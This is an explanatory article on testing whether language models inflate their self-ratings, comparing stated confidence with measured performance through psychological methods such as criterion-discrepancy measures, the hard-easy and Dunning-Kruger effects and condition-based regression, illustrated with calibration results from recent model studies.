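# Comparing Language Models' Self-Ratings with Their Measured Performance as a Test of Self-Enhancement

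## What does it mean to measure self-enhancement against a criterion?

In personality and social psychology, self-enhancement is the tendency to hold an unrealistically positive view of oneself. The most direct way to detect it is to measure a person's ability or behaviour independently and check whether their own account is more favourable than the measure supports. Researchers have begun to apply this comparison to language models, since they can also answer questions about their performance and behaviour.

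Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) made one such comparison in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They gave 100 software engineering tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit code and run commands. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at 22% of the tasks. When the same model reviewed the finished work, its average estimate of the chance of success was 77%.

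A psychologist who saw a student misjudge an exam by 55 percentage points might well call it self-enhancement. The term is narrower than "error" because it covers only misjudgements about oneself that are in one's own favour. It usually implies some persistence too, since anyone may misjudge a single exam. Sedikides and Gregg (2008) distinguish four levels at which psychologists use the term: an observed effect, an ongoing process, a personality trait and an underlying motive. The Gemini figures are evidence of an observed effect, a favourable discrepancy on one set of tasks. It would take further evidence to show a general disposition towards favourable self-description, let alone anything like a wish to look good.

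### The criterion-discrepancy method

In *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment*, a review covering 299 samples and about 127,000 people, Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues (2018) call comparisons of this kind "criterion-discrepancy measures" and regard them as the field's gold standard. Their example is intelligence. Suppose a man puts his own IQ at 120 and then scores 105 on a test. The test score is the criterion, the outside measure used to check his self-rating. Subtracting the criterion from the self-rating gives 15 points of inflation. A woman who guesses 100 and scores 115 shows 15 points of deflation, and both people may sincerely believe their own ratings.

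Much of the method's present form comes from work in the 1990s. John and Robins (1994), in *Accuracy and bias in self-perception*, had people take part in a managerial group discussion and rate their own performance, then compared those ratings with ones from fellow group members and staff. On average, participants rated themselves more favorably than others rated them. But the differences between individuals were much larger than this average effect, ranging from self-enhancement to what John and Robins call self-diminishment. A single average for a dozen language models could likewise hide large differences between them.

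Delroy Paulhus and Oliver John extended the approach to intelligence in 1998, comparing self-reports with scores on cognitive ability tests. Dufner and colleagues quote them as saying that such discrepancies reflect "only self-report inflation". In the same year, Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) applied the approach to behaviour, comparing what people reported about themselves with observers' codings of their acts as they occurred. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, later sorted the criteria into two types. Operational criteria are concrete indicators such as test scores, grades or videotaped behaviour. Social consensus criteria are the average ratings of informed observers, which researchers use where no test exists.

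The method is attractive because it separates self-enhancement from real ability. Someone who claims to be highly intelligent, and is, does not count as self-enhancing. Researchers cannot make this distinction from a questionnaire alone because, as Paulhus and colleagues point out, a respondent who denies ever swearing may be trying to look good or may simply not swear.

Measuring self-enhancement against a criterion has drawbacks. A given measure typically covers one narrow ability, so it reveals little about a person's overall self-view. Statisticians also disagree about whether to subtract the criterion or remove it by regression. And the researcher has to collect both self-ratings and criterion data, and the criterion data usually take more work. Paulhus and colleagues proposed a shortcut, a questionnaire on which people rate their familiarity with 150 names, events and products, 30 of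 them invented. Any claim to know an invented item is necessarily inflated. In a preliminary sample of 44 students, the tendency to claim familiarity correlated .40 with the students' ratings of their own general knowledge.

A criterion is much easier to collect for language models than for people, at least where questions have known answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six question sets, the largest with more than 3,000 items. Few human studies could ask each participant that many questions.

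### Comparison with the average person

In the main alternative to the criterion-discrepancy method, people compare themselves with others. In *Portrait of the Self-Enhancer* (2003), Taylor, Lerner and colleagues had participants rate themselves against the average college student of their age and gender on 42 qualities, from academic ability to selfishness. In such studies, typically between 67% and 96% of people see themselves as better than their peers, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect.

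The better-than-average effect looks like strong evidence of self-enhancement in a group, because a majority cannot all be above the median. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because some of those who claim to be better than average are right, and a social-comparison score does not identify them. The word "average" is also ambiguous. *The Better-Than-Average Effect Is Observed Because “Average” Is Often Construed as Below-Median Ability* argues that people often take "average ability" to mean something below the median, in which case a majority can truthfully claim to exceed it.

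For years the two methods led to opposite conclusions about whether self-enhancement is healthy. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that mildly inflated self-views are common and go together with contentment, productive work and good relationships. Critics replied with studies in which people who rated themselves more highly than friends, peers or examiners rated them came across as narcissistic or poorly adjusted. Paulhus Lab's *Self-Enhancement*, a short history of the dispute, attributes the disagreement to measurement, because the favourable findings came largely from better-than-average ratings and the unfavourable ones from discrepancies.

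Each side had a plausible objection to the other's measure. A capable person may accurately rate herself above average and also be happier. In line with this, *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias* (2008) found that the favourable correlates of social comparison disappeared after controlling for the target effect, which is roughly how positively other people see the person being rated. Taylor and colleagues doubted the judges, since uninvolved observers can be harsh, people close to the person can be generous, and clinicians can be inclined to find pathology.

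Dufner and colleagues identified a more specific fault in some of the unfavourable studies, which used the same people's ratings to measure both self-enhancement and adjustment. Suppose a researcher subtracts friends' ratings of a person's leadership from the person's own rating, then asks the same friends how happy the person seems. Friends who think poorly of someone tend to give low ratings on everything. Their low leadership rating widens the gap and their low happiness rating counts as maladjustment, so the two correlate even if the person's self-view is unrelated to either. Self-enhancement correlated −.17 with adjustment as judged by others in the three studies with this design, and +.12 in the 29 studies without it. The negative figure is based on only 437 people, but Dufner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they separately analysed how favourably others regard self-enhancers.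 That correlation was −.22 in the eight studies with the flawed design and close to zero (.02) in the rest.

Self-enhancement correlated with self-reported well-being about equally under both methods, at .20 for criterion-discrepancy measures and .18 for measures based on self-report alone. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the view that real ability explains the whole benefit, because using a criterion controls for most or all of the effect of ability. Current evidence therefore suggests that people with inflated self-views have slightly higher well-being, and that a positive gap between self-rating and criterion is not by itself a sign of disorder.

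The same artefact also affects studies of language models, although little of the argument about health applies to them. Suppose a researcher takes a model's self-rating of its conduct and subtracts one judge's score for that conduct. If the researcher then correlates the difference with the same judge's opinion of the model's quality, the subtraction will push the correlation in a negative direction.

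### Three senses of overconfidence

Studies of language models more often speak of overconfidence than of self-enhancement, and the word has three meanings that Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), pulled apart:

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly, and got three, has overestimated her score.
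- Overplacement is thinking that one did better relative to others than one did, e.g., guessing that one's score was the best in the class when half the class scored higher.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Asked for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the answer to questions such as the length of the Nile, people give ranges that contain it less than half the time.

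When applied to performance, the criterion-discrepancy method measures overestimation, while better-than-average ratings are meant to measure overplacement. The two tend to move in opposite directions, although researchers have often treated them as interchangeable signs of self-enhancement. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses.

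Moore and Healy explain the pattern as a result of sensible guessing under uncertainty, which doesn't require vanity. If everyone expects to score five out of ten on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores two, a quiz taker will have a rough sense that it went badly. She knows that such impressions are unreliable, so her estimate falls between her expectation and her impression, perhaps at three and a half. She has even less information about other people, so her estimate for them stays closer to five. She has then overestimated her own score and also placed herself below her peers. A gap on a hard test is therefore weak evidence of a self-flattering tendency, in a person or in a model.

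The Gemini result shows overestimation on difficult tasks, but not whether the model would rank itself above other models or human programmers. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested for overplacement by having a model answer questions and estimate its confidence, both as itself and in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. They then compared its overconfidence in those roles with its overconfidence in its own answers. The same model plays the "others" in this test, so the test is a looser counterpart of the human experiment.

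Separating overestimation from overprecision is harder. Most studies ask for the probability that a particular answer is correct, and being too sure of an answer also means overestimating the chance that it is right. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own tests. Studies could separate the two by asking for an estimate of the total score on a test and for how certain that estimate is.

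### What a language model can rate

Models most often rate their own accuracy on individual items. The model answers a question and states the probability that its answer is correct, and the criterion is the answer key. Models averaged 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy across the question sets of Michael and colleagues.

A model can also rate a skill, or its competence at a kind of task. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) collected ratings on several dimensions related to competence and found strong agreement between a verbal scale and a numerical one. This suggests that the ratings are more than random output, but a stable rating may still be wrong, and checking its accuracy requires comparing it with performance.

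The third subject is conduct, such as how often a model flatters users, refuses requests or gives long-winded answers. For harmful behaviour, self-enhancement means reporting too low a rate, so a model that reports deceiving users in 1% of conversations but does so in 10% has inflated its self-rating. Establishing the criterion also takes more work than using an answer key. Gosling and colleagues observed that psychologists have no complete record of everything a person does and must rely on evidence about particular acts. Researchers can log everything a model writes during a test, but someone still has to decide what counts as flattery.

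When self-ratings are probabilities, three properties matter. Overconfidence is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated model assigns an 80% probability of being correct to each answer in a set, 80% of those answers are correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

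The three can diverge, as a made-up example shows. Each of these models attempts ten tasks and succeeds at six.

| Model | Predictions | Overconfidence | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every task | 0 | Perfect | 0.5 |
| B | 95% for the six successes, 85% for the four failures | +31 points | Poor | 1 |
| C | 90% for five tasks and 30% for the other five, with three successes in each group | 0 | Poor | 0.5 |

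Model A rates its general ability accurately but can't predict which tasks it will fail. Model B greatly overrates its performance, but a user who knew this could use its ratings to separate its successes from its failures without error. Model C looks unbiased on average only because its errors cancel out. In the opening case, Gemini had a 55-point gap and its estimates also barely separated working code from broken code, since its reviews had an AUROC of 0.51.

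Comparing self-ratings with a criterion can give three results. The self-ratings may be steadily inflated, exceeding the criterion across tasks, wordings and occasions, or steadily deflated, falling below it just as consistently. They may also be noisy, which means that the gaps have no stable direction or the self-ratings are unrelated to the criterion. An average can hide which result holds. For example, the models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by nine points overall but underconfident on the easiest question sets.

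*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that the models' self-ratings were noisy, in that they did not predict behaviour, whether behaviour was judged by raters or measured directly from the text, for example by word counts. This result is about whether models that claim more of a trait also display more of it. It is compatible with a shared bias, because raising all 25 models' self-ratings by the same amount would leave every correlation unchanged. To determine whether models inflate their self-ratings, a study has to report the size and direction of the gap between self-ratings and behaviour on a common scale.

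People who consistently rate themselves above the criterion may believe their ratings, which Paulhus and colleagues measure as self-deceptive enhancement, or may present them to an audience without believing them, which they call impression management. The gap between self-rating and criterion is the same size in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as whether people still inflate their ratings when there is no audience to impress.

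## How is the gap computed, and when does the arithmetic mislead?

Different patterns of answering can produce the same gap between self-rating and measured performance, and some of them involve no favourable view of oneself. How much a gap means therefore depends on the formula researchers use and on the difficulty and length of the test.

### Differences and residuals

The simplest measure is the algebraic difference. If S is a model's self-rating and T is its score on the criterion, then

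gap = S − T

The main alternative is the residual, for which Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, cite John and Robins. The researcher takes a group of models, fits a straight line that predicts their self-ratings from their scores, and records how far each self-rating lies above or below the line:

residual = S − (a + bT)

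Here a is the intercept of the line and b is its slope, which is how many points self-ratings rise for each extra point of score. The two measures can give sharply different results, as four invented models show.

| Model | Self-rating | Score | Difference | Self-rating predicted by the line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 75 | +10 | 84.3 | +0.7 |
| B | 80 | 60 | +20 | 81.7 | −1.7 |
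| C | 80 | 40 | +40 | 78.3 | +1.7 |
| D | 75 | 25 | +50 | 75.7 | −0.7 |

The line has a slope of about 0.17 and an intercept of about 71.4. Model D overrates itself by 50 points, more than any other model, but its residual is slightly negative because even very low-scoring models in this group tend to rate themselves in the mid-seventies.

A residual only compares a model with the rest of its group. Residuals from a fitted line of this kind always sum to zero, so unless every model falls exactly on the line, some will look self-enhancing and others self-diminishing, whatever the general level of their ratings. If all four models raised their self-ratings by 10 points, every difference would grow by 10 and every residual would stay the same. Residuals therefore cannot show whether language models in general inflate their self-ratings. They can still identify models that rate themselves higher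 than others with similar scores, but adding a fifth model would move the line and change the residuals of the other four.

Differences are meaningful only if S and T share a scale. If a model rates its coding at 8 out of 10 and passes 60% of a coding test, it hasn't necessarily overrated itself by 20 points, because 8 out of 10 may not mean passing 80% of that test. Residuals avoid this problem because the regression converts one scale into the other.

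### The same answer on a hard test and an easy one

Suppose a model always rates its chance of success at 80%. Its self-rating is 40 points too high on a test where it succeeds 40% of the time, and 15 points too low on a test where it succeeds 95% of the time. Two research teams using these tests could therefore publish opposite conclusions about the model, even though its self-rating was the same on both.

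In the data of Michael and colleagues, Claude Haiku 3, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, had an average confidence of 67.4% on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 67.5% on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. It solved 29.1% of the puzzles and answered 88.4% of the reading questions correctly. Its gap was therefore +38 points on the puzzles and −21 on the reading questions, even though its confidence was nearly the same on both.

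If self-ratings follow the line a + bT, where T is the measured score, the gap is a + (b − 1)T. When b is less than 1, the gap falls as scores rise and may turn negative at a high enough score. If the self-rating is the same at every score, b is 0 and the gap falls by one point for each point of score. In the four-model example, self-ratings change from inflated to deflated at a score of about 86.

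Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Comparing logic puzzles with reading questions is a rough way to study it, because the two tests differ in more than difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore designed a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. It gives a model an American's sex and an age that person has reached, then asks it to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the actual probability.

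For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Between the hardest and easiest versions, the actual probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46, so the gap changed from inflation to deflation.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how strongly each model's overconfidence increased with difficulty. The coefficient would be 1 if confidence did not respond to difficulty at all and 0 if it responded fully. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables, but the hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded answers that showed signs of this.

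An average gap therefore depends heavily on the mix of hard and easy questions. Michael and colleagues attribute their overall figure of nine points of overconfidence partly to the number of difficult items in their tests.

### Regression to the mean and the Dunning-Kruger effect

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported that the least competent people overestimate themselves the most, and psychologists have argued over the same arithmetic ever since. In the first study, 65 Cornell students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored each student by how closely those ratings agreed with the ratings of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Students in the top quarter placed themselves somewhat too low. Further studies of logic and grammar gave similar results.

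Kruger and Dunning explained this as a "dual burden". For example, people need the same knowledge to write a grammatical sentence as to recognise one, so those who lack it make mistakes and fail to notice them.

The obvious objection is regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Students with very low or very high scores will therefore have self-ratings that are, on average, closer to the middle. Kruger and Dunning accepted that this was inevitable but argued that it could not fully explain their results, because regression alone would produce errors of similar size at the top and bottom, and the errors at the bottom were much larger.

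Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, replied that regression combined with the better-than-average effect produces unequal errors. In the joke study, students placed themselves at the 66th percentile on average, 16 points too high. The bottom quarter was really at the 12th percentile, 38 points below the middle of the group, but placed itself at the 58th, only 8 points below the average self-placement. This gives a slope of about 0.2. With the same slope, a top quarter at the 88th percentile would place itself at about the 74th. The errors are then +46 points at the bottom and −14 at the top. Regression contributes +30 points at the bottom and −30 at the top, and general optimism adds 16 to both.

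In their replication, Krueger and Mueller found that the errors were no longer lopsided after they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several variables that might have explained the errors as Kruger and Dunning proposed, but none did.

Part of the regression comes from luck in the test scores. Suppose a model answers half of all questions of some kind correctly in the long run and always predicts that it will get 70%. If a researcher gives it ten different sets of 100 questions, it might by chance score 43 on one set and 57 on another, with gaps of 27 and 13. Across the ten sets, the correlation between score and gap is exactly −1, although the model's ability never changed. Luck that raises the score the researcher uses to rank the sets also lowers the gap by the same amount.

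McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) say in *Skill and self-knowledge* that the most effective remedy is to measure skill on one set of trials and compute the gap on another. This weakens the Dunning-Kruger pattern but does not address the other source of regression, which is that people are generally poor at estimating their overall performance and fall back on some common default. An optimistic default will be far too high for the unskilled and about right for the skilled. According to the blog Replication Index, this second source is the larger problem, and Kruger and Dunning's reply to Krueger and Mueller dealt only with the reliability of the tests.

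The ends of the scale also limit the gap. Someone at the 3rd percentile has almost no room to underestimate themselves, and a model that scores 97% can overrate itself by at most three points. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) builds such limits into its account.

McIntosh and colleagues then tested the dual-burden explanation directly. They measured the skill of 151 students and alumni with 48 visual reasoning puzzles, then gave them 90 more and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Weaker participants' ratings carried less information about which answers were right, but these participants had less information to begin with and used it about as efficiently as stronger participants did. They were also appropriately less confident. Differences in performance, not self-insight, accounted for nearly all of the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

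If the weakest language models show the largest gaps, that is poor evidence that they have a special inability to judge themselves. The gap may still matter in practice, because a user who trusts a weak model's "80%" will accept many wrong answers, whatever the reason for the number.

### The code-model study

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports that they do. The study gave multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages to six models, ranging from Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. Each model stated a confidence between 0 and 1 with every answer, and its average for a programming language was its "absolute confidence" in that language. The researchers also showed the models pairs of questions and asked which one they were more confident of answering. They converted these choices into "relative confidence" scores using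 rating systems like those that rank chess players.

Mistral and Phi-3, both small models, had average confidence well above their performance, while GPT-4o's was closer to its performance. The gap was also wider in rarely used programming languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. This looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, both between models and between one model's strong and weak subjects.

Luck probably explains little of it. The scores and the gaps came from the same questions, a design that McIntosh and colleagues warn against. But most of the languages had 1,000 questions, enough to keep the sampling error of a score below two percentage points. Luck matters more for rare languages with few questions, such as Ceylon, which had 90 and a possible error of about five points.

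A more serious alternative explanation is that the self-ratings may not vary with performance. A model that stated 80% confidence in every language would show its widest gaps in the languages it knew least, and the study doesn't compare its results with that baseline. The study lists a purely statistical cause as one of three possible explanations and leaves the choice between them to future work.

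The study's correlations do not settle the matter because they use a different quantity. The study defines overconfidence as confidence minus performance, but "overestimation" in its tables is absolute confidence minus relative confidence. This quantity correlates positively with performance, at .775 when both are ranked. Taken at face value, that means better performers overestimate more, as the study acknowledges, which is the reverse of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The results for languages and for models are also identical, including a p-value of about two in a hundred million, but a correlation of .775 among only six models could not produce a p-value nearly that small.

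Relative confidence has the same limitation as a residual. The models only compared questions with one another, and the researchers rescaled the results so that the lowest-ranked question received 0 and the highest 1. A model that became 20 points more confident about everything would make the same choices and receive the same scores. The study suggests that stronger models may be underconfident, since their relative confidence falls below their performance, but the scaling could have produced that gap.

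The researchers repeated the analysis with models playing different personas, with more random sampling of answers and with ten paraphrases of the prompt. The rank correlations ranged from .71 to .82. These checks indicate that the result is stable, but they use the same measure of overestimation as the original analysis and so have the same problem.

The comparisons of confidence with performance support the more modest conclusion that the models' confidence varied less than their performance did. To show more, researchers could rank the languages using half of the questions and compute the gaps on the other half. They could also check whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones less well in the languages where it is weak, after allowing for the difference in performance.

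### Relating the gap to a third variable

Researchers often want to know what self-enhancement goes along with, e.g. whether people who overrate themselves are happier. With language models, the outcome might be how much users trust a model. Researchers usually compute each gap and correlate it with the outcome.

In *Enhanced versus simply positive*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018) object that this procedure cannot separate the effect of an inflated self-view from that of a positive one. Because the self-rating is part of the gap, anything that correlates with high self-ratings will tend to correlate with the gap too. In their reply to critics, Humberg and colleagues illustrate this with four fictitious people whose happiness is exactly twice their self-view and does not depend on their ability.

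| Person | Ability | Self-view | Happiness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 5 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Kate | 1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Sam | 1 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Ray | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

A researcher might report the .38 correlation between the gap and happiness as a benefit of self-enhancement, even though Kate overrates herself far more than Tom does and is less happy.

Their alternative, condition-based regression analysis, keeps the self-rating S and the criterion T separate and predicts the outcome H from both:

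H = β₀ + β₁S + β₂T + error

A larger gap goes with a better outcome only if two conditions hold together:

- β₁ > 0, meaning that of two people with equal ability, the one with the higher self-view does better.
- β₂ < 0, meaning that of two people with equal self-views, the one with less ability does better.

In the table, β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 0, so the second condition fails and only the positive self-view matters. For trust in language models, the second condition would hold only if users placed more trust in the less accurate of two models that state the same confidence. They would seldom have a reason to, so a correlation between the gap and trust would most likely reflect stated confidence alone.

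For significance testing, Humberg and colleagues recommend an equivalent pair of conditions:

|β₁ − β₂| − |β₁ + β₂| > 0 and β₁ − β₂ > 0

The left-hand expression is positive only when the two weights have opposite signs. This condition must be statistically significant, but the other only has to hold numerically, so the researcher runs one significance test instead of two.

Humberg and colleagues applied the method to three studies of how people rate their own intelligence, with 566 participants in total. Their results suggest that many effects previously credited to self-enhancement come from positive self-views alone. Dufner and colleagues found a correlation of .20 between criterion-discrepancy measures and well-being. To the extent that this correlation comes from simple gap scores, it may partly reflect positive self-views rather than self-enhancement.

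Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf (2017), in *Self-Enhancement: Conceptualization and Assessment*, criticised discrepancy measures generally and argued that the new method shares their flaw. As Humberg and colleagues quote them, the difference between β₁ and β₂ depends on β₁ "much like S – T is dependent on S". The reply was that the method never relies on that difference alone. For instance, if β₁ is 5 and β₂ is 3, the difference is positive but the test fails because β₂ is not negative. The reply is convincing on the statistics. Krueger and colleagues had already allowed that requiring both weights to be significant and of opposite signs may be a conservative test.

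Fiedler also objected in 2021 that the method gives wrong conclusions when there is a suppressor effect, meaning that the weight of one predictor changes markedly, or even changes sign, when another enters the equation. For example, more able people might be happier overall, yet less happy than less able people with the same self-view. The method's defenders answered that all of Fiedler's simulated data did contain a positive association between the gap and the outcome, so the method was right to report one. Humberg and colleagues had already accepted in 2018 that such an effect can exist even when ability and happiness are positively correlated.

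The method may also be difficult to apply to language models in practice, because it needs enough cases to estimate two weights and most studies compare a handful of models. It works poorly when self-ratings and scores are very highly correlated. Among people, self-rated and measured intelligence correlate at only about .3, according to Humberg and colleagues, but in the invented example of models A to D the correlation is .93.

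### Bias and error

Krueger and colleagues also doubted whether a discrepancy is the right measure. Heck (2017), in *Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, points out that only people whose self-rating exactly equals the criterion avoid being labeled. In research comparing people's expected donations to charity with their actual donations, a difference of one cent would have been enough for a label.

Heck and Krueger propose to separate bias, the claim to be better than average, from error, which occurs only if that claim is false. Heck tested the distinction with a 20-question sports quiz. Of 189 participants, 123 estimated that they had scored higher than the average person. Seventy-nine of them were right and 44 were wrong, although the 123 estimates together would normally count as strong evidence of self-enhancement.

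Using the ordinary gap identifies a different set of people. Overall, 89 participants overestimated their own score, but only 34 of them had also falsely claimed to be above average. The other 10 people who made that false claim had not overestimated their score, but had wrongly assumed that everyone else did worse.

Observers also distinguish between true and false claims of being above average. In *Social Perception of Self-Enhancement Bias and Error*, Heck and Krueger (2016) had 200 people judge fictitious test-takers. Participants considered those who falsely claimed an above-average intelligence score much less competent than those whose claim was true.

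Suppose models A to D each rated itself above the group median of 50. All four would show the bias, but only C and D would be wrong. B would be right about its rank, even though its self-rating is 20 points too high. This classification is useful when a yes-or-no claim matters, such as whether a model is the best one available for a job. Otherwise the gap is a better measure, because the classification treats a model that narrowly misses the median the same as one that falls far below it.

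### Telling a gap from noise

A gap of one cent, or of one percentage point, may be nothing more than chance. The score on a test is only an estimate of how often a model would succeed at tasks of that kind, and its standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 35%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which puts the 95% margin at between 9 and 10 points either way. If the model had predicted 42% on average, the gap of 7 points would be well within the range of chance. If it had predicted 55%, the gap of 20 points would be about four standard errors. The 55-point gap of the Gemini coding agents, also measured on 100 tasks, is about 13. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, a researcher needs 400 tasks to halve it.

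When a model makes a separate prediction for each task, it is better to subtract each result (1 for success, 0 for failure) from its prediction and calculate the standard error from the spread of those differences, which also accounts for variation in the predictions. Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but some may not be. For example, several SAT questions may refer to one passage, and a model that misreads it may get them all wrong, so the effective number of tasks is smaller than the number of questions. Large studies also produce some statistically significant gaps by chance. With eleven models and six question sets, about three of the 66 gaps would be significant at the 5% level even if every model were unbiased.

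The self-rating is also noisy, particularly when a model gives one number for a whole test. Michael and colleagues set most of their models to give their most probable answer every time, which makes a result reproducible but hides how much it depends on the wording. Asking repeatedly, with paraphrased questions and some randomness in the sampling, shows this variation. If a model's estimates have a standard deviation of 6 points, averaging 20 of them reduces the error of the self-rating to about 1.3 points. The error in the score is still 5 points, and only more tasks can reduce it. Repetition also shows how reliable the self-ratings are, and low reliability limits how closely they can correlate with anything else.

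Adding more tasks or repeating them doesn't help with the fixed-answer problem, since a model that always outputs "80%" is perfectly reliable. Researchers need to compare gaps across levels of difficulty instead. The accuracy and confidence figures of Michael and colleagues give the following gaps, in percentage points, for three of their models.

| Question set | Claude Haiku 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | OpenAI o3 |
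|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | +38 | +55 | −15 |
| True-or-false trivia | +12 | +17 | −3 |
| SAT reading | −21 | +2 | −22 |
| Science questions | −10 | +3 | −15 |

Claude Haiku 3 switches from inflation to deflation as the questions get easier, as a model with insensitive self-ratings would. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, comes closest to steady inflation. Its gap was positive on all six question sets in the study. The gap on SAT reading is within the range of chance, but the gap on science questions, where its accuracy was 91%, is more than three standard errors. OpenAI's o3 rated itself too low on all four of these tests, though it answered at least 86% of the questions correctly on each. Its average confidence was within two points of its score on the other two question sets, where it scored just over 50%.

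A gap that stays positive at every level can still mislead, because a model that always answered "95%" would also show one on almost any test. Llama's confidence was 89% on the LSAT puzzles, of which it solved a third, and 95% on the science questions. Its consistent overestimation on these tests therefore comes largely from a high default confidence that hardly changed with difficulty.

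## What should the model be asked, and what should its answer be checked against?

A gap between a model's self-rating and its measured performance counts as inflation only if both refer to the same thing. Suppose a researcher asks a model how good it is at programming and checks the answer against a benchmark. If the two differ, the model may have misjudged its ability, but the question may also have been vague or the benchmark faulty.

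### Matching the question to the test

The safest question is what percentage of the test tasks the model will solve, because researchers can compare the answer directly with the percentage it does solve. The self-ratings and scores also have to come from the same version of the model. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so self-ratings from March and scores from June may belong to different versions.

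A model's measured performance also depends on its tools and budget. The research organisation Epoch AI runs many models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that documents these tests, a major upgrade in February 2026 changed the software through which models act, the computing environment and the token limits. Scores improved significantly when Epoch AI re-tested key models. The same self-rating from the same model might therefore have been too high before the upgrade and accurate afterwards.

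The self-rating prompt also needs to include the test conditions. Epoch AI's instructions for each attempt list the tools and the token budget, and forbid changes to the tests because a model could otherwise fail for sensibly renaming a function. A model that predicts its score without this information has to guess the conditions as well as its own performance.

Timing affects what the right answer is. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two probabilities:

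- before reasoning: P(correct | question)
- after answering: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

Suppose a model solves a problem in seven out of ten attempts. If it is asked before the next attempt how likely it is to succeed, 70% is the right estimate, whatever happens on that attempt. If it is asked afterward how likely its answer is to be correct, and the answer is wrong, the ideal estimate is close to zero. The first estimate should therefore be checked against the success rate over repeated attempts, and the second against the correctness of that one answer.

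Researchers who can run only one attempt per task can still measure average overconfidence, because luck evens out over many tasks. Single attempts are more of a problem for AUROC, because even perfect advance estimates of the chance of success would not reach an AUROC of 1. Some tasks with a 70% chance of success will fail, and some with a 30% chance will succeed.

Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give both estimates and rewarded it for matching each estimate to its own criterion. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best single-estimate method.

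### When a reasoning model predicts "in advance"

When asked how likely it is to solve a short problem, a reasoning model may work out the answer in its hidden reasoning and then state its confidence in that answer. Its estimate is then after-the-fact, even though it looks like one made in advance.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, faced this problem when they tested models on 1,140 short Python tasks. They set the reasoning budget to zero, so the models had to predict without working through the task. For a fair comparison, the models must then attempt the tasks without reasoning too. The results therefore describe reasoning models without their main strength, which Barkan and colleagues acknowledge is a significant limitation.

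Another approach is to forbid the model from solving the problem. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) warns the model that it fails the task if it starts on a solution, and caps its output at 256 tokens. This is easy to do, but researchers can't check that the model complied if its reasoning is hidden, and 256 tokens may be enough to solve an easy problem.

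Long tasks avoid the difficulty because a model cannot finish them in its head. To fix a bug in a large program, for example, it has to open files, run code and react to what it finds. In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues could therefore leave reasoning switched on. They gave models up to 70 tool calls for each SWE-bench Verified problem and asked after every call how likely they were to succeed within that limit. Using long tasks is probably the best of the three approaches for current coding agents, provided that the benchmark is sound.

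### Numbers, labels and choices

Most studies ask for confidence from 0 to 100, but models use few of the available values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 values, and its three most frequent values accounted for 78% to 92% of its ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

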